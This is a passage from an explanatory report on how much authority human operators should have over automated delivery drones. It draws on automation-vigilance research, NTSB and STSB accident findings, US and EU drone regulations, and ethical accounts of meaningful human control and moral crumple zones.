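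A delivery company could use its own simulator to test how well its operators would rescue a drone after hours of uneventful watching, which these experiments cannot show. Operators would supervise the usual fleet for a full shift, and the software would make a serious mistake at an unannounced time, such as sending a drone into closed airspace. Other operators would face the same mistake on the same routes with less automation. The company would need to run many shifts because each would provide only one or two failures.

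### Keeping operators able to help

To keep operators' skills from fading, Bainbridge suggested that they control the system by hand for a short time in every shift or, if that is impractical, practise on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach the system's basic behaviour, but fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one. An operator who would meet a real emergency once in 130 shifts could practise several in an hour on a simulator. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, Bainbridge argued that training for extreme situations should teach general ways to solve problems rather than set responses to particular faults. Operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most expensive training because they rarely have to step in.

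The case for practice is strong because skills fade, but none of these drone experiments tested whether practice preserves them over long periods of watching. Zhou and colleagues' result also suggests that training people to steer may make them worse at deciding when to supervise. Companies should have operators practise the actions their job will require. If operators will never steer, an hour spent choosing where to send a drone with a weak battery is probably more useful than an hour of steering.

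Evidence that clearer displays help operators is mixed. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) tested displays that made the automation's activity easier to see. The displays helped when the automation controlled individual components, but in a third experiment, where it carried out whole procedures, they did not find the same benefits. A display that shows the flight computer driving one motor unusually hard therefore has better support than one that explains why the software has rerouted four drones, though an operator with a large fleet probably needs the second display more.

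Several people in the Chalmers study were confused about when the drone had taken its picture, and Andersson and Othman recommend showing how old the information is. They have not tested this, but it is easy enough to be worth doing anyway, since an operator looking at a garden clearly needs to know whether the picture is two seconds or two minutes old. Displays cannot solve the vigilance problem, though. Bainbridge noted that operators won't keep watching even a good display if the automation almost never fails.

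Giving operators something active to do has the best experimental support of the three. Endsley and Kiris linked the loss of awareness to passive processing, and Rebensky and colleagues found that people corrected more of the drones' mistakes when they had to confirm each label. Confirming did not significantly increase workload compared with veto. But the missions in the Rebensky study lasted five minutes, and after five hours people might confirm labels without looking.

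The task also has to be useful. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. On a large fleet, constant approvals would also use up the time operators need for exceptions.

A company could instead ask the operator to judge one garden in 20 before seeing the software's decision. At 96 flights an hour, the operator would judge about five pictures an hour, which would take less than a minute. This would not protect the other 19 customers, but it would keep the operator used to looking at gardens and might reveal mistakes the software makes repeatedly. The company could also include old pictures of real hazards, as long as no drone was waiting for the answer. These would give the operator more hazards to find without making the software fail more often, which Bainbridge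 warned would destroy trust in it.

None of these remedies helps if the operator has too little time. Bainbridge thought that failures that unfold in seconds required a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. She thought engineers should not build the system if they could not provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. For slower failures, the drone can respond first and leave the rest to a person. Marchbank describes this approach at Textron Systems, which makes the Aerosonde drone. If the engine fails, the drone reduces its electrical load and heads back to base by itself, so the operator can use the first moments to work out what has gone wrong.

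## What delivery drone accidents show about the division of control

After a crash, investigators can sometimes work out whether a person had the time, information and authority to prevent it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and its Swiss counterpart, the STSB, have published findings on several accidents involving delivery and cargo drones. Both agencies look for causes and do not assign blame.

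| Accident | Time a person had | What that person knew | Would more human authority have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Amazon drones, Oregon, December 2024 | Under 4 s once the motors stopped | Not published | No |
| Matternet drone, Zurich, May 2019 | 22 s of growing vibration | The drone's position, but not its vibration | Not without better information |
| Two Amazon drones, Arizona, October 2025 | Over 7 min between the first collision and the second departure | Not published | Yes, for the second drone |
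| Pyka cargo drone, West Virginia, March 2026 | Several passes before landing | Wrong tree heights | No, because the pilot already had it |

### Motors that stopped in the air

*Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg article reprinted by Claims Journal, reports that two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed during testing at Pendleton, Oregon, on 16 December 2024. The first dropped a package at a dummy house, flew back and began to land. At 217 feet it cut the power to all six propellers and fell. Four minutes later, the second did the same at 183 feet.

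Both drones measured their height with lidar, a sensor that bounces laser light off the ground. The readings were wrong, so the software registered a landing and switched off the motors, as it should after a real landing. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of one of the official records, gives the probable cause as an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update". Bloomberg reported that rain had caused the faulty readings, but according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day.

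A fall from 217 feet takes about 3.7 seconds, so no operator could have noticed the problem and restarted the motors. An operator would have had four minutes to act on the second drone, and could perhaps have made it hover. But it would still have had to land eventually, and the lidar would probably have given it another false reading. The useful human decisions came earlier, when engineers chose the sensors and tested the update.

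Amazon's previous model, the MK27, also had two metal prongs that were pushed in when it touched the ground. People familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the MK27 registered a landing only when at least two of its three sensors indicated one. Under that rule, a faulty lidar reading would not have registered as a landing while both prongs were still extended. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said it had found other ways to replicate the prongs' function. It has since added more sensor inputs, and the FAA approved changes to the altitude system in March 2025. Regardless of who is right about the prongs, a single sensor should not be enough to stop the motors, because that is as irreversible as releasing a parcel.

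Sensors other than lidar can also cause this failure. The NTSB found that in June 2019, strong vibration made the autopilot of an Aurora test aircraft (not a delivery drone) switch to "ground" mode and slow the rotors in flight.

NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes a related problem Amazon had at Pendleton on 21 February 2025. Staff were testing the MK30's "safe contingent landing", in which the drone finds somewhere to land. They put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30 while it hovered there. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended to avoid it and hit the cart. After coming to rest on the ground, it made an unplanned takeoff, began to swing and crashed.

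The MK30 responded to the hazard above it but failed to stay clear of the one below. A collision avoidance system that prioritizes avoiding aircraft over avoiding obstacles would do the same, which would be right if the other aircraft had people on board. The second takeoff is harder to excuse. After an emergency landing, there is no reason for a drone to take off again until a person approves it, and waiting does no harm. The NTSB lists the pilot's control of the aircraft among its findings but does not explain what the pilot did or could have done.

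### A fault the flight director could not see

In 2019, the drone company Matternet was carrying laboratory samples in Zurich for Swiss Post. A flight director monitored each drone's GPS data over the mobile phone network and had four commands: land, hold, resume and return. Nobody could steer a drone by hand once it was out of sight.

STSB's *Final Report No. 2390* reconstructs a flight on 9 May that lasted just over a minute. The drone had three motion sensors, but its software could use only two of them and was comparing the first and third. At 10:38:24, the third sensor's readings began to differ sharply from those of the other two, and the drone started to pitch back and forth. The software could not determine which of its two conflicting readings was wrong, although a reading from the second sensor could have resolved the disagreement.

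At 10:38:46 the disagreement passed a preset limit. The drone stopped all its motors and fired a parachute. A sharp edge on the drone then cut the parachute's cord, and the drone fell about 100 metres into a wood where a group of children were playing. Two kindergarten teachers saw it hit the ground about 50 metres away. Nobody was hurt, but nobody heard the warning siren either. (The log records the impact two seconds after the shutdown, although a fall from 100 metres takes at least four and a half.)

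The flight director had no reason to act because the data he was watching did not show the vibration. Once the shutdown began, none of his four commands could stop it. Better information might have helped him a little, but more authority without it would not have helped. In the earlier worked example, an operator needed 18 seconds to respond to an alert, including the delay on the link. At that speed, a vibration alarm at the first sign of trouble would have left the flight director about four seconds to spare, with a swinging drone still 100 metres up.

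The STSB thought that later software, which can compare all three sensors and isolate a faulty one, would give a flight director more time. It probably would if one sensor were faulty, but on this flight all three recorded strong vibration. The investigators suspected a bird strike or a damaged propeller, so a better comparison might only have delayed the crash. They also recommended changing the conditions that trigger the shutdown, so that a flight in trouble would end in a more controlled way.

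A similar drone had come down in Lake Zurich on 25 January. A short circuit had cut the power to its GPS, and within seconds the drone stopped its rotors and opened its parachute. According to IPC (2019), the safety mechanisms "worked flawlessly". The STSB pointed out that both flights ended in a total loss and that the flight director had no chance to intervene in either. Both descriptions are accurate, but a drone that could hover by camera for a minute would have given a person time to decide what to do.

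Matternet added a backup power circuit after the first crash. After the second, Swiss Post stopped the flights until January 2020, while independent experts reviewed the operation. The experts judged its safety standards high and made four recommendations.

### Nine minutes between two collisions

The strongest case for human authority comes from Tolleson, Arizona, where two MK30s on commercial delivery flights hit the same crane on 1 October 2025. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the agency's records, covers the first drone, and a second entry covers the other:

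| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The crane arrives at a job site 1.25 miles from Amazon's base |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and sees no obstructions |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone departs |
| 09:49:03 | Its data stop at about 200 feet, just west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone departs |
| 09:58:04 | It begins to drop from about 200 feet |
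| 09:58:08 | Contact ends at about 60 feet, just east of the crane |

The crane reached about 197 feet, and the planned route was at about 200. The investigators do not say whether either drone detected the crane. According to FLYING, it is unclear whether the second drone hit the crane before or after it started to drop. That drone was heading east and its last position was beyond the crane, so the collision probably caused the drop.

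For the first flight, the operator had authority but probably no useful information. Amazon scanned the area twice a day, and the latest scan was nearly three hours old. An operator who checked the route against that scan would have found nothing wrong.

The second drone left more than seven minutes after the first drone's data stopped, which was ample time for someone to recognize a problem and order a hold. The drone was still at the base during that time, so a hold would have been safe and would only have delayed a delivery. The person who knew most was the crane operator, who had felt the first impact and stopped work to investigate, but he could not command a drone. The investigators do not say what Amazon's remote pilot saw or when the company learned of the collision, so it is impossible to tell whether the pilot missed a warning or never received one.

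A simple automatic rule could have prevented the second collision as well. If a drone vanishes mid-route, the software could ground every flight due to pass that spot until a person has found out why. Sometimes the cause would be a failed radio, and a few customers would wait ten minutes unnecessarily, but the company would not depend on one operator noticing that one symbol among dozens had stopped moving.

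Shepardson (2025) reported in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* that Amazon paused its Arizona flights the next day and planned to resume them the day after. According to Particle.news' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*, Amazon's review found no fault in its systems, and the company added visual inspections for moving obstructions. More inspections should help, but workers raised this crane in half an hour, so even an hourly check could have missed it.

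The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, a US pilots' group, told the FAA that two crashes into the same obstacle "would seem to indicate that a systemic problem exists". That assessment is fair regardless of how the drones' sensors performed, because Amazon launched a second drone towards the place where the first had just disappeared. The NTSB has published its factual findings but has not published a probable cause.

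### When people supply the wrong information

In some accidents, people had ample authority and made the mistake themselves. On 17 March 2026, the company Pyka was testing the Pelican Cargo, a wheeled drone shaped like an aeroplane, at Summit Point, West Virginia. NTSB Reports (2026) lists a pilot in command, a remote pilot, a ground station operator and two observers, one of them beside the tallest obstacle. The drone made several passes to let the crew check its approach and its clearance from the terrain. The pilot then decided to land, and the drone flew the landing itself. At about 60 feet, its wing hit a tree, and the drone struck a power line and broke up on the ground.

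Staff had measured the nearby trees as 46 feet tall, but from the level of the runway, and the trees stood on lower ground. The planning software treated the 46 feet as the height above the trees' base, so it placed the treetops too low. If the ground there was ten feet lower than the runway, for example, the error would have been ten feet. The staff had also missed one tree that was about 15 feet taller than the rest.

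The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the wrong height. The drone had no sensor for detecting obstacles, and the investigators thought one could have detected the tree and automatically aborted the landing. Five people with time to spare therefore protected the drone less well than a suitable sensor might have. The pilot based the approval on passes that had seemed clear, but it is difficult to judge from the ground how far a wing will pass above a branch.

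A battery caused a simpler accident at Pendleton on 10 November 2023. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 347993* (2023), which summarises the NTSB's findings, says someone had fitted an Amazon test drone with an undercharged battery. The drone delivered its package and was climbing away when it detected low voltage and began an "urgent land maneuver". This was the right response, but it came too late, and the drone ran out of power on the way down. The best time to catch the mistake was before takeoff. If the drone had blocked its own launch because of the weak battery, the company would have lost a few minutes.

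In both accidents, a person gave the drone information about the world that nothing checked. A company can guard against this by programming the drone to reject an instruction when its own measurements contradict information a person has given it. This gives the drone more authority over whether a flight starts or continues, but neither accident is a reason to remove people from delivery operations.

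### Cables and power lines

The most recent crash has no official cause yet. On 20 November 2026, an Amazon MK30 drone delivered a package in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit. According to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*, the drone hit a cable as it climbed away, lost a propeller, and landed on the roof of a neighbour's garage or shed, tangled in power lines. Amazon reported no injuries. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026) reports that the FAA and the NTSB are investigating.

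On 18 November 2025, an MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, while climbing after a delivery. It made a safe, unplanned landing with damaged propellers. According to ESA's *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025), the drone climbs vertically after dropping a package, then rejoins its route. It drops packages from about 13 feet, so it had presumably already descended past the cable and should have missed it if it climbed by the same path. It may have drifted, but that is a guess.

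An operator would have had little chance of preventing either strike during the climb, because a thin cable is hard to see on video and the drone reaches it within seconds. People can do more beforehand, when the company decides whether an address is suitable. Someone could look at pictures of the garden, mark the cables and refuse the address if the gap is too narrow.

Wing's best-known accident happened on 29 September 2022, when one of its drones ended up on a power line in Browns Plains, Queensland. *Wing delivery drone crashes into power lines in Australia* (Wessling, 2022) reports that about 2,000 homes lost power for 45 minutes and 300 for three hours. Wing told DroneXL (2022) that the drone had made a "precautionary controlled landing". If so, the contingency action may have worked as programmed and the drone still landed in a bad place. But the public accounts come from the companies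 involved and do not explain why the drone landed or whether a person ordered it to, so this accident is not evidence for or against human control.

### Why the accident record is a poor guide

These accidents make operators look less useful than they may be. When an operator notices a crane and holds a drone, the delivery is late but the news doesn't report it. If operators stopped 95 of every 100 drones heading for trouble, the public would hear about the other five and might conclude that operators never help. The same is true of the drones, because nobody publishes a list of the helicopters they avoided or the failed batteries they switched away from.

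Investigators do not study every event. The NTSB declined to investigate the Waco strike, which it called a "non-action event". Several of the accidents it did investigate happened during test flights, and Amazon says it designs its tests to push the aircraft to its limits. The February 2025 test deliberately included two hazards, so it is weak evidence of how often a similar accident would happen during customer deliveries.

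Amazon's drones appear in most of these cases, but that does not show that they are more dangerous than Wing's or Zipline's. Comparing the companies would require knowing how many hours each had flown, over what sort of places, and what each counted as an accident. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Flight Anomaly Reports* (2024) sets out a form for reporting minor unexpected events in normal drone operations. The agency wants to use the combined data to help set performance standards. Neither the FAA nor the large delivery companies appear to publish how often operators step in, or how often they succeed.

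The few available figures allow only rough estimates. In April 2019, Swiss Post reported more than 3,000 completed flights. The two crashes in January and May of that year suggest a rate of about one crash per 1,500 flights. With only two crashes, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from one in 400 to one in 12,000.

Amazon's crash rate is probably much lower. The company reported hundreds of thousands of deliveries between January and August 2026. Two of its crashes in commercial service made the news that year. One was the crash near Detroit. FLYING's *Amazon Drone Suffers Another Crash in Texas* describes the other, in February, when an MK30 hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. If Amazon made at least 200,000 deliveries, that is at most one publicised crash per 100,000. The true rate could be several times higher if other crashes didn't make the news.

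Zipline's record of no injuries in more than 2.3 million flights is the most reassuring figure. By a common statistical rule, if something has not happened in *n* trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*, which for Zipline gives an upper limit of about 1.3 injuries per million flights. That limit is low for a single flight, but Zipline and Uber are aiming for a million deliveries a day. If the flights stay much the same, the record does not rule out an average of one injury a day at that scale.

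Engineers can also calculate an accident rate from the reliability of a drone's parts. The STSB assumed that a motor unit fails once in 1,600 hours on average. A four-motor drone, which cannot fly on three, would then crash about once in 400 hours. For a six-motor drone, which can survive losing one motor, the STSB estimated about one total failure in 85,000 hours, but it counted each pair of failed motors twice, so the figure should be about 171,000. These calculations help engineers choose a design, but they leave out other causes of accidents, such as faulty software updates, cranes and badly charged batteries.

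To judge how much authority operators should have, regulators would need each company to report its flight hours, every intervention and what prompted it, and every automatic recovery. Even with this data, a drop in interventions could mean that the drones have improved or that operators have stopped paying attention. Replaying each intervention in a simulator to see what the drone would have done on its own would help distinguish between these explanations.

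## Authority and responsibility in law

Lawmakers have to decide who is responsible for a flight and what that person must be able to do. The United States and the European Union have traditionally assigned responsibility to a pilot who can direct the aircraft. Delivery companies now fly dozens of drones per pilot under special approvals, and a proposed US rule would eliminate the pilot's role.

### The pilot in command

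Part 107, the main US rule for small drones since 2016, requires every flight to have a remote pilot in command, one person who is both "directly responsible" for the flight and has final authority over it. The pilot must also have "the ability to direct" the drone so that the flight stays within the rules. An autopilot may fly the drone, but only if the pilot can redirect it.

The pilot bears this responsibility even when working for a company. DroneLife (2025) points out that a waiver covering all of a company's flights had to be in one person's name, which made that person liable for those flights.

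Part 107 also limits each pilot to one drone at a time, which must stay within sight. The FAA can waive both limits, as it did for the Wing pilots who may fly up to 100 drones, but it cannot waive the line-of-sight limit for flights that carry other people's property for payment. BVLOS delivery companies therefore need a certificate under Part 135, the rules for charter and commuter airlines. By law, the FAA must issue one if it finds that a company "properly and adequately is equipped and able to operate safely". The companies also need exemptions from rules that make little sense for a drone, such as the requirement to carry certain documents on board.

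Under Part 135, the company and the pilot share responsibility. The pilot has final authority over the aircraft, while the company is responsible for operational control, which US regulations define as authority over "initiating, conducting or terminating a flight". The company must list in its manual the people who may exercise operational control. If a drone vanished mid-route and another was about to follow it, the pilot and those people would all have the authority to keep the second drone on the ground. This overlap is useful as long as they don't each assume that somebody else is dealing with the problem.

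### The Part 108 proposal

The FAA (2025) published its proposal for Part 108 on 7 August 2025, and the rule was still not final on 8 December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the White House office that reviews regulations had been considering the rule since 10 July, and that Congress's deadline passed on 7 December. The final version may differ from the proposal. Deliveries will continue under Part 135 until the FAA issues the final rule and completes what it calls "prerequisite tasks".

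Under the proposal, no flight has a pilot in command. The FAA would "shift certain operating responsibilities from individuals to organizations", in the words of a passage that DroneXL (2025) quotes from the preamble, the part of the document that explains the rule. The delivery company would have to make sure that its flights were safe and its staff were competent. (The proposal calls the company "the operator".)

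The company would appoint an operations supervisor to take charge of safety, security and training. The preamble describes this person as "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" the operation of all the company's drones. Part 107 uses almost the same words for a pilot with one drone in sight. But the supervisor does not fly the drones and could not follow hundreds of simultaneous flights, so in practice the supervisor's authority would cover matters such as training, procedures and whether to fly on a given day.

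According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, flight coordinators would "directly oversee aircraft operations and intervene to ensure safe conditions ...". They would need at least five hours of experience with the particular drone model in the previous 12 months, but neither they nor the supervisor would need a pilot's certificate. Coordinators could be on duty for up to 14 hours a day, although a person watching a map may start to lose attention within half an hour.

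The fact sheet presents both positions as requirements, but DroneXL interprets the full proposal as requiring a company to have a coordinator only if the drone's manufacturer called for one in its operating instructions. If a manufacturer designed a drone to fly without a coordinator and the FAA accepted the design, nobody would have to watch it.

The proposal would also rule out designs that rely on a stick, yoke, throttle, pedals or a handheld controller with joysticks. Buttons, knobs and touchscreens would be allowed only for simple commands, such as a change of speed, height or heading. The FAA calls this simplified user interaction. A coordinator could still hold a drone, reroute it or send it home if the manufacturer provided those commands, but could not steer it by hand.

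| | Part 107 | Part 135 | Proposed Part 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for a flight | The pilot | The pilot and the company | The company, with a named supervisor |
| Who can direct the drone | The pilot | The pilot | The flight coordinator, by simple commands |
| Drones per person | One, unless the FAA grants a waiver | The number the FAA approves for that company | The number the manufacturer states |
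| Paid delivery out of sight | No | Yes | Yes |

The manufacturer would state the ratio of drones to coordinators in its operating instructions. This makes some sense because the manufacturer knows how often its drones need help. But Wing, Zipline and Amazon all design their own drones, so the company stating the ratio would often save money if the ratio were high. The manufacturer also cannot know whether a particular coordinator will be working next to a busy heliport. According to the fact sheet, the FAA would evaluate proposals to fly several drones at once case by case, which could catch both problems if the agency considers the location as well as the drone.

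The proposal sets a separate limit on a company's fleet. It has two kinds of approval, a permit for simpler operations and a certificate for riskier ones. A delivery company with a permit could have up to 100 active drones, each weighing no more than 55 pounds at takeoff. According to Pilot Institute, a drone training school, the company would also have to keep its drones at least half a mile from any group of 100 or more people. By that description, a school or a busy supermarket could put much of a suburb off limits.

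A hundred drones could make 3,000 flights in a ten-hour day if each flight took 20 minutes and no drone had to wait or charge. That is about as many as Zipline already makes worldwide, so the large companies would need certificates. A certificate has no fleet limit and allows deliveries by drones of up to 110 pounds, but the company needs a formal training programme and a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding and reducing risks. The law firm Pillsbury compares the certificate to those in traditional aviation and expects it to involve closer contact with the FAA.

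### The dispute over manual control

Industry groups and many drone companies objected to the proposal's limits on manual control, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary of public comments in *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025). They argued that the FAA would be removing "the safety backstop of human intervention" and grounding companies that rely on skilled pilots.

Some of the objectors are delivery companies. One of them, the US company DroneUp, "unequivocally opposes" removing the remote pilot and considers "flight coordinator" an ambiguous title for a job that affects safety. A proposal published by DroneXL (2025) in September would keep most of Part 108 unchanged and add a separate pathway for low-risk flights. Each of those flights would have a certificated pilot, who would steer with an ordinary controller or use a simple programmed route.

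The FAA says the pilot's role has been shrinking and will continue to shrink. In the preamble to its proposed Part 108 rule, the agency says the industry increasingly depends on technology, rather than human intervention, to keep flights safe. Commercial UAV News describes Part 108 as the first FAA rule to treat technology as the basis of the operation, whereas earlier rules treated it as equipment for pilots to use. In a comment on the proposal, Diana Furchtgott-Roth of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, defended its "strong safety margins and notable redundancy".

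Stopping a drone and steering it by hand are different powers, and the proposal would take away only hand steering. How much that matters depends on what a remote person could do in the time available. Some of the events from earlier in the flight and from the accident record give a rough idea:

| Event | Time available | What a simple command could do | What a joystick would add |
|---|---|---|---|
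| Faulty software stops the motors at 217 feet | Under 4 seconds | Nothing | Nothing |
| The drone detects a helicopter 2 km away | 25 seconds | Usually arrive too late | Nothing |
| A child runs under a drone hovering at 300 feet | A minute or more | Keep the parcel up or send the drone home | Nothing |
| A drone vanishes near a crane, and another is due to follow | About 7 minutes | Keep the second drone on the ground | Nothing |
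| The drone loses GPS between tall buildings | Until the battery runs low | Move it out slowly, one heading at a time | Finer control, if the link is fast |

The commenters are right that a person can be a backstop, but on a delivery flight that person rarely needs a joystick. To deal with the crane, they only need to be able to hold the second drone on the ground. The exception is a lost GPS signal. Pilots in the FleetScape simulation flew such drones into the open by hand, which would be slower and more awkward for a coordinator who had to tap in headings. But using a joystick over a remote link is also difficult, because with a two-second delay, a drone cruising at 104 km/h travels 58 metres before it responds.

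Manual control matters more for work such as bridge inspection than for delivery. An inspection pilot may spend the whole flight making small adjustments around cables and beams, which would be much harder without a hand controller. The separate route in the September proposal would protect that work without putting joysticks into delivery control rooms.

The FAA's claim is convincing for the stopped motors and the helicopter, where a person is too slow, but it does not justify flying with nobody watching, because someone would have plenty of time to help in the cases of the crane and the child. The preamble describes existing industry practice, in which people have been watching the drones.

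Some of the technology would also lack a long record. According to DroneXL, the FAA would require 150 hours of test flights without a failure that made the drone unsafe. By the statistical rule that gave the upper limit for Zipline's injuries, that result would show only that such failures probably happen less than once in 50 hours, or once in 150 flights of 20 minutes. Failures at that limit would be far too frequent for a delivery fleet. Manufacturers would also have to meet industry standards and provide backups for power and propulsion. But a new drone should probably have more human supervision than one that has flown a million times, and under the proposal the manufacturer's instructions would largely determine how much it gets.

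Aircraft that don't broadcast their position are among the hazards that worry pilots most. In most places, the proposal would not require drones to detect and avoid them. Flying's *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal* reports that pilots' groups consider this insufficient. They have a good case, but it supports better sensors rather than manual control, because the coordinator's map would also miss these aircraft. The FAA reopened the comment period in January 2026 to ask about them and who should give way, as the notice *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* explains.

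### What a flight coordinator should know

Even people who accept that drones will no longer be steered by hand may object to how little training coordinators would need. In *FAA Must Prioritize Safety When Allowing "Beyond Visual Line of Sight"* (2025), the Transportation Trades Department, a federation of US transport unions, calls the proposed five hours too low, and none of those hours would have to come from real deliveries. It compares this with the minimum of 25 hours of paid flights with a check pilot for other commercial operations. The unions want remote pilots to have training and certificates equivalent to those of commercial pilots who fly on board.

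The unions are right that a coordinator would keep some of a pilot's duties. But commercial pilots spend much of their training learning to handle one aircraft, which would not teach a coordinator to notice when one symbol among dozens stops moving. AOPA (2025), the pilots' association that commented on the Arizona crashes, would accept either licences for coordinators and supervisors or a single training standard that every company must follow. A standard written for this job seems the better choice.

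DroneUp suggests matching coordinators' training to that of operations control specialists, who work on the ground for helicopter ambulance companies. These specialists follow the flights, watch the weather and help to decide whether a trip is safe, which is close to what a delivery coordinator does. US rules require them to complete at least 80 hours of initial training. That is far more than the five hours in Part 108, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the five hours are a minimum for experience, not for training as a whole.

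### The European approach

Under EU law, the remote pilot of a drone flying automatically is the person who monitors its course and remains "able to intervene and change the course at any time". EU Regulation 2019/947, which contains the main operating rules, defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene in the management of the flight.

EU law counts a drone as autonomous only if a pilot cannot step in, which is close to level 5 on the JARUS scale. Even a drone that plans its own route, avoids helicopters and chooses its own landing spots is therefore not autonomous in EU law if a pilot can take over.

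The definition also does not distinguish between having the power to intervene and being able to use it in practice. A company could add a stop button and argue that its flights were no longer autonomous, even if the pilot would hardly ever press it in time. With 16 drones in the air, the pilot would have to be able to intervene "at any time" in any one of them. A regulator who took the phrase seriously would ask how long the pilot usually takes to respond, and whether a button that only makes the drone hover counts as letting the pilot change its course.

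The EU sorts drone flights into three categories by risk. The "open" category covers simple flights within sight and does not allow autonomous operation. Deliveries beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) usually fall into the "specific" category, where the company has to assess the risks and get authorisation. The riskiest flights go into the "certified" category, whose rules resemble those for crewed aircraft. In the specific category, the company must name a remote pilot for each flight unless the operation is autonomous, in which case it must still allocate the pilot's duties in its procedures.

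Companies usually assess flights in the specific category with SORA, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment developed by JARUS, the regulators' group behind the automation levels. The company first describes the flight, then scores the risk to people on the ground based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. It subtracts points for measures that reduce harm, such as a parachute. It then rates the chance of meeting other aircraft and combines the two results into a level from I to VI. The higher the level, the more evidence the company needs that its drone, staff and procedures are reliable.

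A drone 1.5 metres wide that flies at 29 metres per second over a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre has an initial ground risk of 6 in version 2.5 of SORA. If the company subtracts one point because most people are indoors and another for a parachute, the ground risk falls to 4. The flight is then at level III if the risk of meeting other aircraft is low and level IV if it is moderate.

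The company could subtract another point if its crew could see most of the ground below and steer the drone around people. An operator watching 16 symbols on a map would not meet that condition. In this respect, SORA is better than a definition based on the power to intervene, because it gives credit for what the crew can see and do.

SORA also treats people as a source of risk. Its safety objectives include training, fitness for duty, a suitable display, protecting the drone from a pilot's mistakes, and recovering safely after one. None of this determines in advance whether a person or a machine should make a given decision.

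Some of its guidance does seem to assume that a pilot has time to act. Where the risk of meeting other aircraft is low, a drone should respond within five seconds of the pilot's command and be able to descend to a safe height in under a minute. If the descent took the full minute and followed the 18 seconds allowed for the operator and the link in the earlier example, a helicopter closing at 80 metres per second would cover more than 6 km before the drone reached a safe height. A company that relied on this manoeuvre would need early warning, a much faster descent or a drone that acts by itself.

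### An operator with 16 drones and a stop button

A law can require a stop button without ensuring that the person beside it has any real control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposed a more demanding test. The paper was mainly about weapons, where campaigners had called for "meaningful human control" but had not agreed on what it meant.

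Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control over autonomous systems. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts of the situation. Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others could fairly hold that person responsible for the outcome. Neither condition requires anyone to operate the controls during the flight.

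Suppose an operator supervises 16 drones and can press a button to make any of them stop and hover. One drone is about to lower a parcel into a garden. Above all, it should respond to the need to avoid hurting anyone. If its software reliably detects people and aborts the delivery, the drone responds to that need without the operator. The button helps when the operator has information the drone lacks, such as a customer's warning that her children are outside.

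But the operator can press the button only when free, and in the earlier queue example an operator with 16 drones was busy 40% of the time. Pressing it can also be dangerous while a drone is avoiding a helicopter. The button therefore improves tracking over the garden some of the time and may weaken tracking in the air.

Tracing is harder to satisfy because each person understands only part of the system. The operator knows that the button stops a drone, but may not know that the software relies on a single height sensor during descent. The engineer who chose the sensor may not know that the company has started flying in heavy rain. The manager who gave the operator 16 drones may not know about the sensor or the rain. Perhaps nobody understands enough to answer for a resulting crash. A company can correct this by giving someone the job of understanding the whole operation and the authority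 to change it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account is more useful for finding gaps in a design than for approving one, because it does not specify how fully a design must meet the two conditions. It sets no threshold for tracking, for example, so it is unclear whether a drone that fails to detect 2% of the people under it would pass. People's reasons can also conflict, as when a customer wants her parcel quickly and a neighbour wants less noise.

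### When the operator takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes what can happen when responsibility is unclear. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the machine takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

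One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Many accounts still focused on the operators' errors. Elish makes a similar argument about Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected and left the crew to fly with unreliable speed readings, and the pilots then stalled the aircraft.

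In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

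The safety driver was partly to blame, since she might have been able to brake if she had been watching the road. But Uber had assigned her to watch a car that nearly always drove itself, and the NTSB criticised the company for doing too little about the complacency this causes. Blaming her alone would leave the next driver prone to the same complacency.

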